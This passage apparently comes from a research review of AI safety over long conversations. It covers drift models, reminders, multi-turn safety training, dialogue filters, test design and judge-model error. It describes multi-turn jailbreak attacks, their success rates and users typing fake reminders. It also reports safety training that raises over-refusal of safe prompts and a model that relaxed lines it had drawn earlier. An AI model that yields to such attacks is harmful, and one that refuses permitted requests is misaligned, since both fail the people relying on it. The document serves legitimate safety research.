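| Llama-3.1-70B | −1.05 | 14.8 | −1.01 | 15.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.43 | 20.4 | −2.44 | 17.6 |

Divergence levelled off at different values for different models, as expected if the endpoint depends on the model. Reminders lowered the estimated endpoint for the 8B model from 20.4 to 17.6 but slightly raised it for the 70B model.

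The fall to 17.6 is weak evidence, because a process that followed the fitted equation would never settle there. In that equation, each turn multiplies the distance from equilibrium by 1 + *k*. For the 8B model with reminders, this factor is −1.44, so a distance of 1 becomes 1.4 on the other side of equilibrium, then 2.1 on the original side.

A negative slope can also appear when nothing is pulling the model back. If each turn's divergence varied randomly around a fixed average, with no influence from the previous turn, the slope would be −1, and most of the slopes are close to that. Eight turns contain only seven changes, and the published rank correlations are all values that seven data points can produce. Over so few steps, even a random walk, which has no restoring force, usually gives a negative slope.

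A second experiment used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in shopping and air travel. The tested models played customers with goals such as exchanging a keyboard. Average divergence was 5.8 for Llama-3.1-8B, 6.8 for Qwen2-7B and 6.9 for Llama-3.1-70B. Restating the customer's goal at turns four and seven lowered these averages by 6 to 12%. A judge model's ratings of how well the replies fitted the customer's goal and profile rose from 2.7–2.9 out of 5 to 3.3–3.4. In some runs, drift resumed after the reminders.

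The 70B model was closer to GPT-4.1 than the 8B model was in the writing task, but further from it in the customer-service task. So the endpoint seems to depend on the task as well as the model.

None of these experiments measured safety. The conversations lasted about ten turns at most, and all the models except GPT-4.1 were small open ones. Divergence also includes any difference in style from GPT-4.1, so a model that always phrased things differently would show a stable divergence even if it never forgot its goal. The paper is also inconsistent about GPT-4.1's divergence from itself, which is below 0.05 in one place but estimated at 1.8 in the table. The experiments are reasonable evidence that drift need not keep growing, but they can't show where a model's safe-response rate would settle.

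### Reminders that restate the rule

If the restoring force also erases the effect of a reminder, a single reminder has little influence later on. With λ at 0.8, a reminder that lowers divergence by 1 lowers it by only 0.11 ten turns later. Repeating the reminder every five turns lowers average divergence by 1, and repeating it every turn lowers it by 5. On this account, regular reminders move the endpoint, but only while they continue.

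The evidence for repetition is limited so far. In *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues compared three assistants over 12 turns with nine simulated users. One assistant received periodic grounding, another a single safety instruction, and the third neither. Two judge models rated how far each assistant endorsed the user's unsupported beliefs, on a scale from −1 to 4.

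Periodic grounding lowered the score by 0.55 points compared with no intervention (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.73). But it scored only 0.03 points lower than the one-time instruction, and the interval included a difference of about 0.2 in either direction. The two may have scored similarly because an instruction stays in the context and can keep working for twelve turns. The pilot scored whole conversations, so it doesn't show whether the one-time instruction was losing its effect by the end.

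A reminder can also be tailored to what the user is asking for. In *SafeMT*, Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to read a dialogue and its accompanying image, infer the harmful request behind them and identify the type of risk. The system then gives the main model that request and the relevant safety rule. This made most of the tested models safer, except for two older LLaVA-NeXT models. It also worked better than a guard model trained on single questions, but two Llama models became prone to refusing too much.

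This suggests that many models can still follow a safety rule late in a dialogue if reminded of it. It doesn't show that they had forgotten the rule, because the reminder also described what the user was probably trying to do.

Without this help, the 17 models tested gave harmful replies an average of 19% of the time to single requests and 49% of the time in eight-turn dialogues. The gap between the best and worst models shrank from 31 percentage points to 15, but only because of the two LLaVA-NeXT models. Among the other 15, the gap grew from 11 points to 15, while the ratio between the highest and lowest odds of a harmful reply fell from 2.3 to 1.8. The researchers had also edited refusals out of the prepared dialogues, which removed one thing that might have helped a cautious model stay cautious.

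### Reminders in Claude

Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists a "long_conversation_reminder" that the company adds to the user's message in its consumer apps to help Claude "keep its instructions over long conversations". Claude should follow it when relevant and otherwise continue as normal. Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), the prompt for the previous version, explains that Anthropic never sends reminders that reduce Claude's restrictions, which matters because a user could type a fake one.

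Neither prompt gives the reminder's wording, the length of conversation that triggers it, or any measurement of its effect, so the prompts don't show whether the reminder makes Claude's fiftieth reply safer.

Some users dislike the reminder. An opinion piece in UX Magazine complains that the safety system is visible to users, and cites user reports that every extended conversation eventually turns into a discussion of the reminders. "Every" is probably an exaggeration, but a reminder that becomes the topic of conversation has clearly failed in one respect. Fortune's *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (2026) describes another complaint, but the reminder may not be the cause, which the article says nobody, including Anthropic, seems to fully understand.

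Under other rules in the Fable 5.1 prompt, a refusal should affect the rest of the conversation. After refusing a request on child safety grounds, Claude must treat all later requests in that conversation with extreme caution. After declining to reproduce song lyrics, it should keep declining narrower or reworded versions of the request. Willison (2026) notes in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* that the lyrics rule appeared within days of news that music publishers were suing Anthropic, so its purpose is probably legal.

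If Claude follows such a rule, a first refusal has a lasting effect by design. But the rule doesn't help if Claude mistakenly complies with the first request, so that first decision matters more. A reminder that arrives regardless of earlier replies can help even after that mistake.

### Training on whole conversations

Training can change the model's disposition, so that it doesn't need a new instruction at each turn. In *SaFeR-Steer*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that accepts images and text, on dialogues of up to ten turns. They first trained the models on 12,934 dialogues with safe and helpful replies, then against a tutor model that scored each reply and adapted its next attack to that reply.

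The reward for a dialogue combined the average score of its replies with the lowest score. If nine replies score 0.9 and one scores 0.1, the average is still 0.82, but giving equal weight to the average and the minimum lowers the reward to 0.46. Training on this reward therefore strongly discourages even one lapse.

Hu and colleagues then measured how long conversations lasted before the first failure. The hazard at a turn is the share of conversations that fail there, out of those that have not failed before. If *d_i* of *n_i* remaining conversations fail at turn *i*, the estimated share that survives through turn *t* is

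*S*(*t*) = (1 − *d*₁/*n*₁)(1 − *d*₂/*n*₂) … (1 − *d_t*/*n_t*)

For the larger model, with 7 billion weights, the share of conversations with no failure through turn eight rose from 12.9% to 71.2% after the training. The average chance of a first failure at each turn fell from about 23% to 4%. The scoring counted a bare refusal as a failure, but the improvement also appeared when only harmful replies counted. By that measure, the share with no failure through turn ten rose from 9% to 80%.

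The training seems to have made failures rarer and recovery more common. Before it, 68% of the larger model's dialogues contained an unsafe reply and 44% ended with a failure. Afterwards, the figures were 28% and 3%. If both counts use the same cutoff, then before the training about a third of the dialogues with a failure recovered by the end, compared with nearly nine in ten afterwards. This suggests that the training changed how dialogues end rather than only delaying failure, which a lower hazard alone would not show.

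The benefit shrank with length when Hu and colleagues tested the smaller model on a separate benchmark, SafeMT. The training cut harmful replies from 26% to 6% in two-turn dialogues, but only from 34% to 21% in eight-turn ones. The model had trained on dialogues that long, so the difference may have come from SafeMT's unfamiliar attacks. Either way, the result is a good reason not to assume the improvement would last for fifty turns.

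The same experiments show that single-turn scores can be misleading. Among three earlier training methods applied to the larger model, the one with the best single-turn safety score, 82.5%, scored 36.7% over several turns. The one with the lowest single-turn score, 74.5%, scored 55.2% over several turns. The multi-turn test had a different pass mark, so the size of these drops means little, but the change in the methods' ranking is informative.

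### How far single-turn training can transfer

Long dialogues are expensive to produce, and no collection can cover every way a conversation might develop. *TRACE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines when training on single requests can also make long conversations safer. It first proves that a low training loss alone does not guarantee safe conversations, because two models can do equally well on the training examples while one responds safely at every turn of a conversation and the other at none.

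They then derive a conditional guarantee. Let *R* be the expected number of unsafe replies in a conversation with the newly trained model. Let *B* be the total risk that the original model would carry in the situations the new model meets. Then

*R* ≤ [1 − ρ(1 − e^(2ε − Δ))]*B* + *L*

In this formula, ρ is the share of the risk that training examples with the same harmful intent cover, and Δ is how strongly training suppressed unsafe output in those examples. ε measures how much the risk can differ between a training example and a real conversation with the same intent, and is unrelated to the noise in the drift equation. *L* is any added risk in situations that training didn't cover.

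If ρ is 0.8, Δ is 3, ε is 0.5 and *L* is 0, the limit is 31% of *B*. If ε rises to 1.5, the limit equals *B*, so the theorem no longer guarantees any improvement. A long conversation about work, a holiday and sleeping pills may differ greatly from a single dangerous question, which would make ε larger. Even a limit below *B* doesn't prove that the new model is safer than the old one, because the two models' replies would lead to different conversations.

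The practical method uses just 400 harmful requests, each with a safe and an unsafe reply. On the safe replies, it gives more weight to words that lead toward a refusal, including early words whose importance only becomes clear later. On the unsafe replies, it makes selected words and their likely substitutes less probable.

Across five models and seven kinds of multi-turn attack, the attacks succeeded 29% of the time on average, compared with 52% for the best earlier method on each model. On Qwen-3.6-27B, every earlier method raised the average success rate above the original model's 47%.

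So single-turn training can transfer, but how well depends heavily on the method. One adaptive attack still succeeded 77% of the time against Qwen-3.5-9B. The training also raised Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on safe prompts from 5.5% to 17.2%. A gentler setting lowered that rate to 12.2%, but the average attack success rate was 31% instead of 27%. An attack counted as successful if any reply was unsafe, so these results don't show whether the training only delayed failures or also helped the model recover.

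### Filters outside the model

A filter can protect a conversation without changing the model. Hu, Robey and Liu (2026), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness Against Multi-Turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, borrow an idea from control engineering, where a barrier function marks the edge of a safe region. Their filter keeps a numerical summary of the dialogue and blocks the user's next message if it predicts that the message would take the dialogue outside that region. In their tests, this worked better than safety training, safety prompts or simpler filters.

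The approach can catch a harmless-looking message that becomes dangerous in context. However, the guarantee that a conversation stays in the safe region depends on the accuracy of the learned prediction. *TRACE* (2026), which presents a different defence with the same name and compares it with this filter, reports that the filter learned from four types of attack on GPT-3.5-turbo, now an old model. A new attack, or a conversation with someone slowly becoming more distressed, may follow a different path from those attacks.

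When a reliable filter screens the user's messages, where a conversation ends up depends on the filter and the model together. Two models with very different dispositions could look equally safe behind the filter, but they would behave differently whenever it missed something. Activation capping works similarly, but it limits the model's internal activity instead of the user's messages.

### Ending or restarting a conversation

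Anthropic has also given some Claude models the ability to end a conversation. The company describes this as a last resort and directs Claude not to use it when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. Ending the conversation is therefore not a solution when a user in crisis keeps asking about sleeping pills.

The Fable 5 prompt allowed Claude to end an abusive conversation after one warning. Willison found that the published Fable 5.1 prompt no longer mentions this feature. According to the model's answer when asked, it would try to redirect the user several times before giving a warning, and these rules were in an unpublished part of its instructions. A model's description of its own instructions isn't fully reliable, but the published prompt is evidently incomplete.

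Ending a conversation doesn't pull it back toward safety, but if the user starts another, the model again has only an opening request to respond to, and its first-turn safety matters again. If the cautious and laxer models from the earlier example had identical chances of slipping and recovering, ending every conversation after ten turns would keep their average safe rates at 66% and 53%. Regular restarts would stop the difference in first-turn caution from fading, but they would also give a persistent user more chances to get an unsafe first reply.

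A restart can erase useful warning signs too. OpenAI introduced safety summaries in May 2026 to preserve them. In OpenAI's tests spanning several conversations, the summaries and related training improved GPT-5.5 Instant's rate of safe responses by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error in a summary could make ChatGPT too cautious or not cautious enough from the first reply of the next conversation.

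## How to test safety beyond the first turn

A developer who adds a reminder, a filter or new training has to test whether it still works at turn fifty. The result can depend as much on the test as on the model, because some ways of counting failures give very different models similar scores.

### What a first-turn test measures

A first-turn test estimates how often a model replies safely when a risky request is the first message. This rate matters because every conversation has a first turn and many end soon after it. The test is also cheap, and it is easy to repeat because every model can receive the same text.

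Testing a model on many prompts helps to locate a problem. Before releasing Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic tested it on single requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without a system prompt, 94.7% of its replies to harmful requests were harmless, compared with 96.3% for Claude Opus 5. Most of the gap came from questions about illegal drugs. In one case, the model declined to name an injection dose but gave details about how to inject more safely. A few dozen long conversations would probably have missed such a small difference.

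First-turn scores near the top of the scale are a poor guide to how safely a model behaves in longer conversations. Five recent Claude models gave harmless replies to at least 99.9% of single harmful requests about child safety, but behaved appropriately throughout only 84 to 89% of longer conversations on the same subject. Having more chances to fail can't alone explain the drop, because if 0.1% of replies failed, a conversation would need about 174 replies to have a 16% chance of containing a failure. The longer conversations must also have contained harder requests, drawn riskier replies or been graded more strictly.

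Models with similarly low first-turn failure rates can also differ widely over several turns. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a Cisco report, tested 15 models with 2,006 single prompts each and with multi-turn attacks. Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 2.2% of the single prompts and 11.2% of the multi-turn attacks, while GPT-5.4 failed on 2.7% and 24.7%. Gemini 3 Pro's failure rate rose from 18% to 73%. Three Amazon Nova models failed less often on the multi-turn attacks than on the single prompts.

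Cisco sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses. Because the two sets of attacks used different kinds of manipulation, the changes don't measure the effect of extra turns alone. The 6,986 multi-turn attacks came from only 1,456 conversations, about 97 per model, so the rates are less precise than they would be if each attack came from a separate conversation.

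### Ways of counting failures

Suppose one model gives an unsafe reply 1% of the time at every turn and another does so 5% of the time, whatever happened earlier. If *p* is the risk per turn, the chance of at least one unsafe reply in *n* turns is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The table gives this any-turn failure rate in per cent.

| Turns | 1% risk per turn | 5% risk per turn | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
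| 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 20 | 18 | 64 | 46 |
| 40 | 33 | 87 | 54 |
| 100 | 63 | 99 | 36 |
| 200 | 87 | 100 | 13 |
| 500 | 99 | 100 | 1 |

On this measure, the models seem to move apart for about forty turns and then converge, even though their safe-response rates stay at 99% and 95% from the first turn to the five-hundredth. The measure approaches 100% for any model with a constant risk above zero, for the same reason as in the earlier case without recovery.

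If replies were independent, a researcher could calculate the risk per turn from an any-turn rate *F* as 1 − (1 − *F*)^(1/*n*). Carryover makes this unreliable. A third model might also give unsafe replies 5% of the time, but in runs that last five turns on average. In fifty turns, 43% of its conversations would contain an unsafe reply, compared with 92% for the model that gives unsafe replies at the same rate but scattered at random.

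The more important measure depends on the harm. One reply that states a lethal dose may be enough to kill someone, so the any-turn rate matters more there. When a chatbot encourages a delusion over several weeks, the share of replies that encourage it is probably more informative.

The collapse rate counts only conversations with a safe first reply, so two models' rates can be based on different scripts. In *TAF-MED*, DeepSeek v4 Pro gave fewer unsafe replies than Llama 4 Maverick at every turn, but its collapse rate was slightly higher. That difference could be due to chance. But Llama opened safely on only 219 of the 500 scripts and DeepSeek on 371, so Llama's rate may exclude many of the hardest scripts because it failed them on the first turn. Jamil and Schmitt advise against ranking models by collapse rate alone. Comparing only the scripts on which both models opened safely would be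 fairer.

Time to first failure has no 100% ceiling. The models with risks of 1% and 5% per turn last 100 and 20 turns on average, however long the test is. But many conversations end before anything goes wrong. In a fifty-turn test, 60% of the first model's conversations contain no unsafe reply. If a researcher drops all such conversations and averages the rest, the results are 23 and 16 turns, and most of the fivefold difference disappears. The survival method that Hu and colleagues used avoids this error by keeping those conversations in the count.

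Recovery is the share of unsafe replies that are followed by a safe one. Across all the models in *TAF-MED*, 495 of the 2,521 conversations with an unsafe second reply had a safe third one. Jamil and Schmitt point out that a safe third reply can't take back advice the user has already read, but recovery still matters for the rest of a long conversation. It is hardest to measure in cautious models, which rarely fail. Grok 4.3 gave 129 unsafe second replies and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 456, so the estimate for Grok is less certain. Planting an unsafe reply in every conversation would solve this.

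Even with a single measure, the gap between models can grow on one scale and barely change on another. In the Cisco tests, the failure rates of the best and worst models differed by 63 percentage points for single prompts and 80 for multi-turn attacks. But the worst model's odds of failing were 83 times the best model's for single prompts and 88 times for multi-turn attacks.

### Who writes the user's messages

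Fixed user messages, as in *TAF-MED*, give every model the same requests, but they can't adapt to the model's replies. If the model asks how many pills the user has taken, the next message won't answer, and if the model has already given a dose, the user may still ask for it in the next message. This is tolerable over three turns, but a fifty-turn script would soon stop resembling a conversation.

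An adaptive simulated user avoids this problem but creates a different one, because the models receive different messages. If model A calms the user down at turn five and model B doesn't, A has an easier conversation by turn fifty. That should count in A's favor when comparing which model is safer to talk to, but it makes the comparison unfair to B when testing which would respond better to a desperate user at turn fifty.

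Replaying real conversations tests a model on messages that actual users wrote. But those users were replying to another chatbot, so their messages may not fit the new model's replies, as in the *DelusionEval* replays. The choice of conversations can also favour one model. OpenAI builds its Production Benchmarks around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. If an old and a new model each failed on a tenth of all conversations, but never on the same ones, then on a set made up of the old model's failures, the old model would score 0% and the new one 100%, though they are equally safe overall. OpenAI says that its scores are not representative of ordinary use, and that it expects earlier models to score lower on attacks designed to defeat them.

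It is hard to know how closely simulated users resemble people. Simulated users don't get tired, have nothing at stake and usually keep going after a refusal. Anthropic used simulated targets to test whether a Claude model could run influence campaigns, and concluded that success with them does not necessarily carry over to people. Results from simulated users in distress may not carry over either. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did worse on self-harm with simulated users but not with real ones, which suggests that the difference can be large.

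Researchers could measure how often real and simulated users respond to a refusal by rephrasing the request, changing the subject or leaving. When the goal is to compare models, it is more important to check whether both kinds of user produce the same ranking. Simulated users who are too persistent would make every model look worse, but the ranking might still be right.

### The swapped-reply experiment

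To find out why two models differ at turn twenty, a researcher has to separate the effect of each model from the effect of the conversation it has produced. Nicholls and colleagues did part of this by giving five models the same delusional history. A fuller experiment would also swap the models' own replies, so that each model continues from what the other wrote.

The closest existing design measures general ability, not safety. *TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models the same conversations of up to eight user messages, in which GPT-4 had written all the earlier replies. The last user message was a request that also made sense on its own. A judge model then compared each model's reply at the end of the conversation with its reply to the same request in a new conversation.

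Nine of the ten models did worse in the conversation. The reply from the conversation won 40% of the time for GPT-5 Chat and 48% for GPT-5.2. The exception was Qwen 3 8B, at 53%. When a weaker model wrote the earlier replies, the scores changed but the ranking mostly didn't, so both the history and the choice of model affected the results.

A safety version could begin with many risky requests on which models A and B both sometimes fail. For each request, the researcher writes nineteen further user messages that make sense whether the model refuses or answers. The researcher saves both models' replies to the opening request.

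The researcher then runs each conversation in four versions. A continues once after its own first reply and once after B's, and B does the same. The user's messages are identical in all four, and from the second turn on each model writes its own replies. The safe-response rates at turn twenty might look like this:

| | After A's first reply | After B's first reply |
|---|---|---|
| A continues | 80% | 74% |
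| B continues | 52% | 46% |

Let *s*_AB be the rate when A continues after B's first reply, and name the other three in the same way. The effect of the model is the average difference between the rows:

*M* = ½[(*s*_AA + *s*_AB) − (*s*_BA + *s*_BB)]

The effect of the first reply is the average difference between the columns:

*H* = ½[(*s*_AA + *s*_BA) − (*s*_AB + *s*_BB)]

Here *M* is 28 points and *H* is 6. They always add up to the gap between A and B in their normal conversations, which here is 34 points (80% against 46%), because *M* + *H* equals *s*_AA − *s*_BB whatever the four rates are. *M* would be close to zero if initial caution mattered only through the first reply, and *H* would be close to zero if the first reply no longer affected the conversation.

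The first reply may also affect one model more than the other. If swapping it lowered A's rate by 12 points and left B's unchanged, *H* would still be 6, so the researcher should publish all four rates and not only the averages.

Model A might react to the unfamiliar style of B's reply rather than its caution. To check this, the researcher can replace A's first reply with one that A wrote to the same request in another run. The researcher can also have someone rewrite B's reply in A's style without changing the information it discloses.

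A large *M* could have two explanations. A may respond more safely than B to the same transcript, or A's earlier replies may have made its own conversation safer by turn twenty. To distinguish them, the researcher can give both models complete nineteen-turn transcripts from A's conversations and from B's, add the twentieth user message and collect one reply. If A and B do equally well on the same transcripts, A's advantage came from its earlier replies. That would still be an effect of trained caution, but it would not protect a user who switched to A late in a conversation that had gone wrong with B.

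The experiment also needs a neutral conversation as a control. The researcher makes the same risky request in a new conversation, after a long conversation in which the user keeps pressing for the same thing, and after an equally long conversation about an unrelated topic such as gardening. The two long conversations should match in amount of text as well as number of turns. If the model replies safely 95% of the time in the new conversation, 92% after the gardening conversation and 60% after the one with the persistent user, length accounts for 3 points of the decline and content for the other 32.

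A variation tests whether the first reply's influence fades as the conversation goes on. The conversation opens with the risky request and a planted reply, moves to a neutral topic such as gardening, and then returns to the request. If the planted reply still affects the model's answer after twenty neutral turns, but not after twenty turns in which the user keeps pressing the request, then the user's pressure overrides it rather than the number of turns.

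This would take a fairly large experiment. With safe-response rates near 50% and 100 independent conversations in each of the four versions, the standard error of *H* would be 5 points, so an effect of 6 points would be hard to tell from chance. About 550 conversations per version would give an 80% chance of detecting it. Adding new requests would help more than repeating the same few.

### Errors by the judge model

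If a judge model becomes less accurate in long transcripts, it can create apparent convergence too. Let *d* be the share of unsafe replies that the judge catches, *f* the share of safe replies that it wrongly flags, and *u* the true unsafe rate. The measured unsafe rate is

*f* + (*d* − *f*)*u*

If a judge catches a fraction *d* of unsafe replies and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of safe ones, the measured gap between two models is *d* − *f* times the true gap. For example, the judge might catch 95% of unsafe replies and wrongly flag 2% of safe ones at turn one, but catch 75% and wrongly flag 15% by turn fifty. If the true gap stayed at 30 points, the measured gap would fall from 28 points to 18.

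False alarms also accumulate in the any-turn rate. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of safe replies, a model that never fails will appear to have failed in about 40% of fifty-turn conversations.

Human labels provide a check on automated grading, but *TAF-MED* extends only to the third turn. The two physicians agreed with each other on 93% of first replies and 91% of third replies, so third replies were only slightly harder to label. GPT-4o missed some failures but ranked the models almost exactly as the physicians did (rank correlation 0.98).

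Most of the physicians' disagreements involved the middle label, "leaky". Counting leaky replies as unsafe would have raised the overall any-turn rate by 7 points and the collapse rate by 9. A study's headline figure can therefore depend on whether the researchers count such replies as unsafe, even when the judge applies the labels well.

Some measures also set only a minimum standard for replies. An addendum to the GPT-5 system card describes using language models to grade replies on a metric called "not_unsafe", which checks only that a reply contains nothing OpenAI's policies disallow. A reply can meet that standard and still be of little help to someone in crisis.

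For a fifty-turn study, people should label a sample from every part of the conversation and from every model. Researchers could also have the judge label late replies twice, once with the full transcript and once without the irrelevant turns, and send the replies with conflicting labels to a person. They shouldn't hide the whole history, because a question about pills can look harmless without what the user wrote twenty turns earlier.

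### What long tests cost

Long conversations take a lot of compute mainly because the model reprocesses the history at every turn. If each turn adds the same amount of text, doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the total amount processed.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. If each user message is 100 tokens and each reply is 200, a first-turn test costs just under one cent and a fifty-turn conversation costs about $3.40, including about $3 for reading. These figures exclude the model's written reasoning, any discount for repeated text, the simulated user and the judge. At the same prices, the four versions of the swapped-reply experiment, with 550 twenty-turn conversations each, would cost around $1,400 per pair of models. A developer can afford this, though human labelling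 could easily cost more.

Testing one reply at the end of a prepared forty-nine-turn transcript costs about 13 cents, and researchers can reuse each transcript with several final requests. A sensible plan would be to run many of these tests, then use complete conversations to check whether the prepared transcripts resemble what the models would produce themselves.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI test

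For its multi-turn tests of Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic had policy experts describe a user's character, goals and tactics. Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote that user's messages. The score is the share of conversations in which the tested model behaved appropriately at every turn. Each risk area has its own grading rules, and Anthropic warns against comparing scores between areas. A new set of tests on influence operations has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each, and counts partial help as harmful.

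Anthropic reports results for the model without a system prompt and for its consumer app, Claude.ai. On child safety, the app's system prompt raised Fable 5.1's score from 84% to 100%. On election integrity, the model scored 90% without the system prompt and 88% with it, a difference within the margin of error. A system prompt can therefore make a large difference in one area and no measurable difference in another. Reasoning settings can also have a large effect. Conley and Chang found that turning on reasoning for Grok 4.1 Fast lowered the success rate of multi-turn attacks by 45 points.

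Anthropic's reviewers also read the transcripts and found that the model sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, and that it "sometimes relaxed a line it had already drawn". These problems were not widespread, but Anthropic still lists keeping to a judgement over a long conversation as an area for improvement. This is direct evidence that early caution does not always last in a recent model. However, Anthropic does not say how often this happened, and it released a successor, Fable 5.2, in November.

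OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with attackers that adapt over several turns. The model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all *n* attacks, so the chance of at least one failure grows with the number of attacks, as it does with the number of turns in a conversation. A model that fails 1% of independent attacks would pass 37% of the time if *n* is 100. OpenAI plots the results for different values of *n*, which is better than choosing one because readers can compare models before their scores all approach zero. It also kept these attackers out of training, so the improvement over earlier models isn't just due to familiarity with them.

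Other OpenAI tests cover self-harm and violence, in cases where the danger is usually not clear from any single message. Astra did better on these tests than its predecessors, both with and without the safety notes that OpenAI carries over from earlier conversations.

Both companies ran these tests without some of the safeguards in their products, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests, so the results are more informative about the models' own dispositions. Since the companies already have the transcripts, they could also publish safe-response rates by turn with little extra work.

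### Official guidance

The European Union's AI Act and its 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI make evaluation part of assessing systemic risks, the large-scale risks of the most capable models. According to Salmani and Lewis, neither document explicitly addresses the limits of single-turn testing.

Conley and Chang make a similar point about other rules. Article 15 of the AI Act requires robustness and cybersecurity testing for high-risk systems from December 2027. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology recommends adversarial testing in its AI Risk Management Framework and a companion document on generative AI. None of these specifies whether the tests should use single prompts or conversations. A regulator might still argue that a general duty to test robustness covers long conversations, but a developer can't learn from the text how many turns would be enough.

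Conley and Chang suggest that developers publish single-turn and multi-turn results together, and that someone review any model whose two failure rates differ by more than 15 points. Eight of their 15 models exceeded that limit. The rule would flag even a model that fails much less often in conversations than on single prompts, and it would miss Claude Opus 4.5, whose failure rate rose fivefold but by only 9 points. If the multi-turn rate counts a conversation as a failure when any turn fails, a developer could also stay under the limit by running shorter conversations.

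Salmani and Lewis propose, more modestly, that any benchmark used to show compliance should state which real conditions it represents. A developer with only first-turn results would then have to say that they cover only opening requests, and a regulator could ask for evidence about later ones, such as the fiftieth turn.
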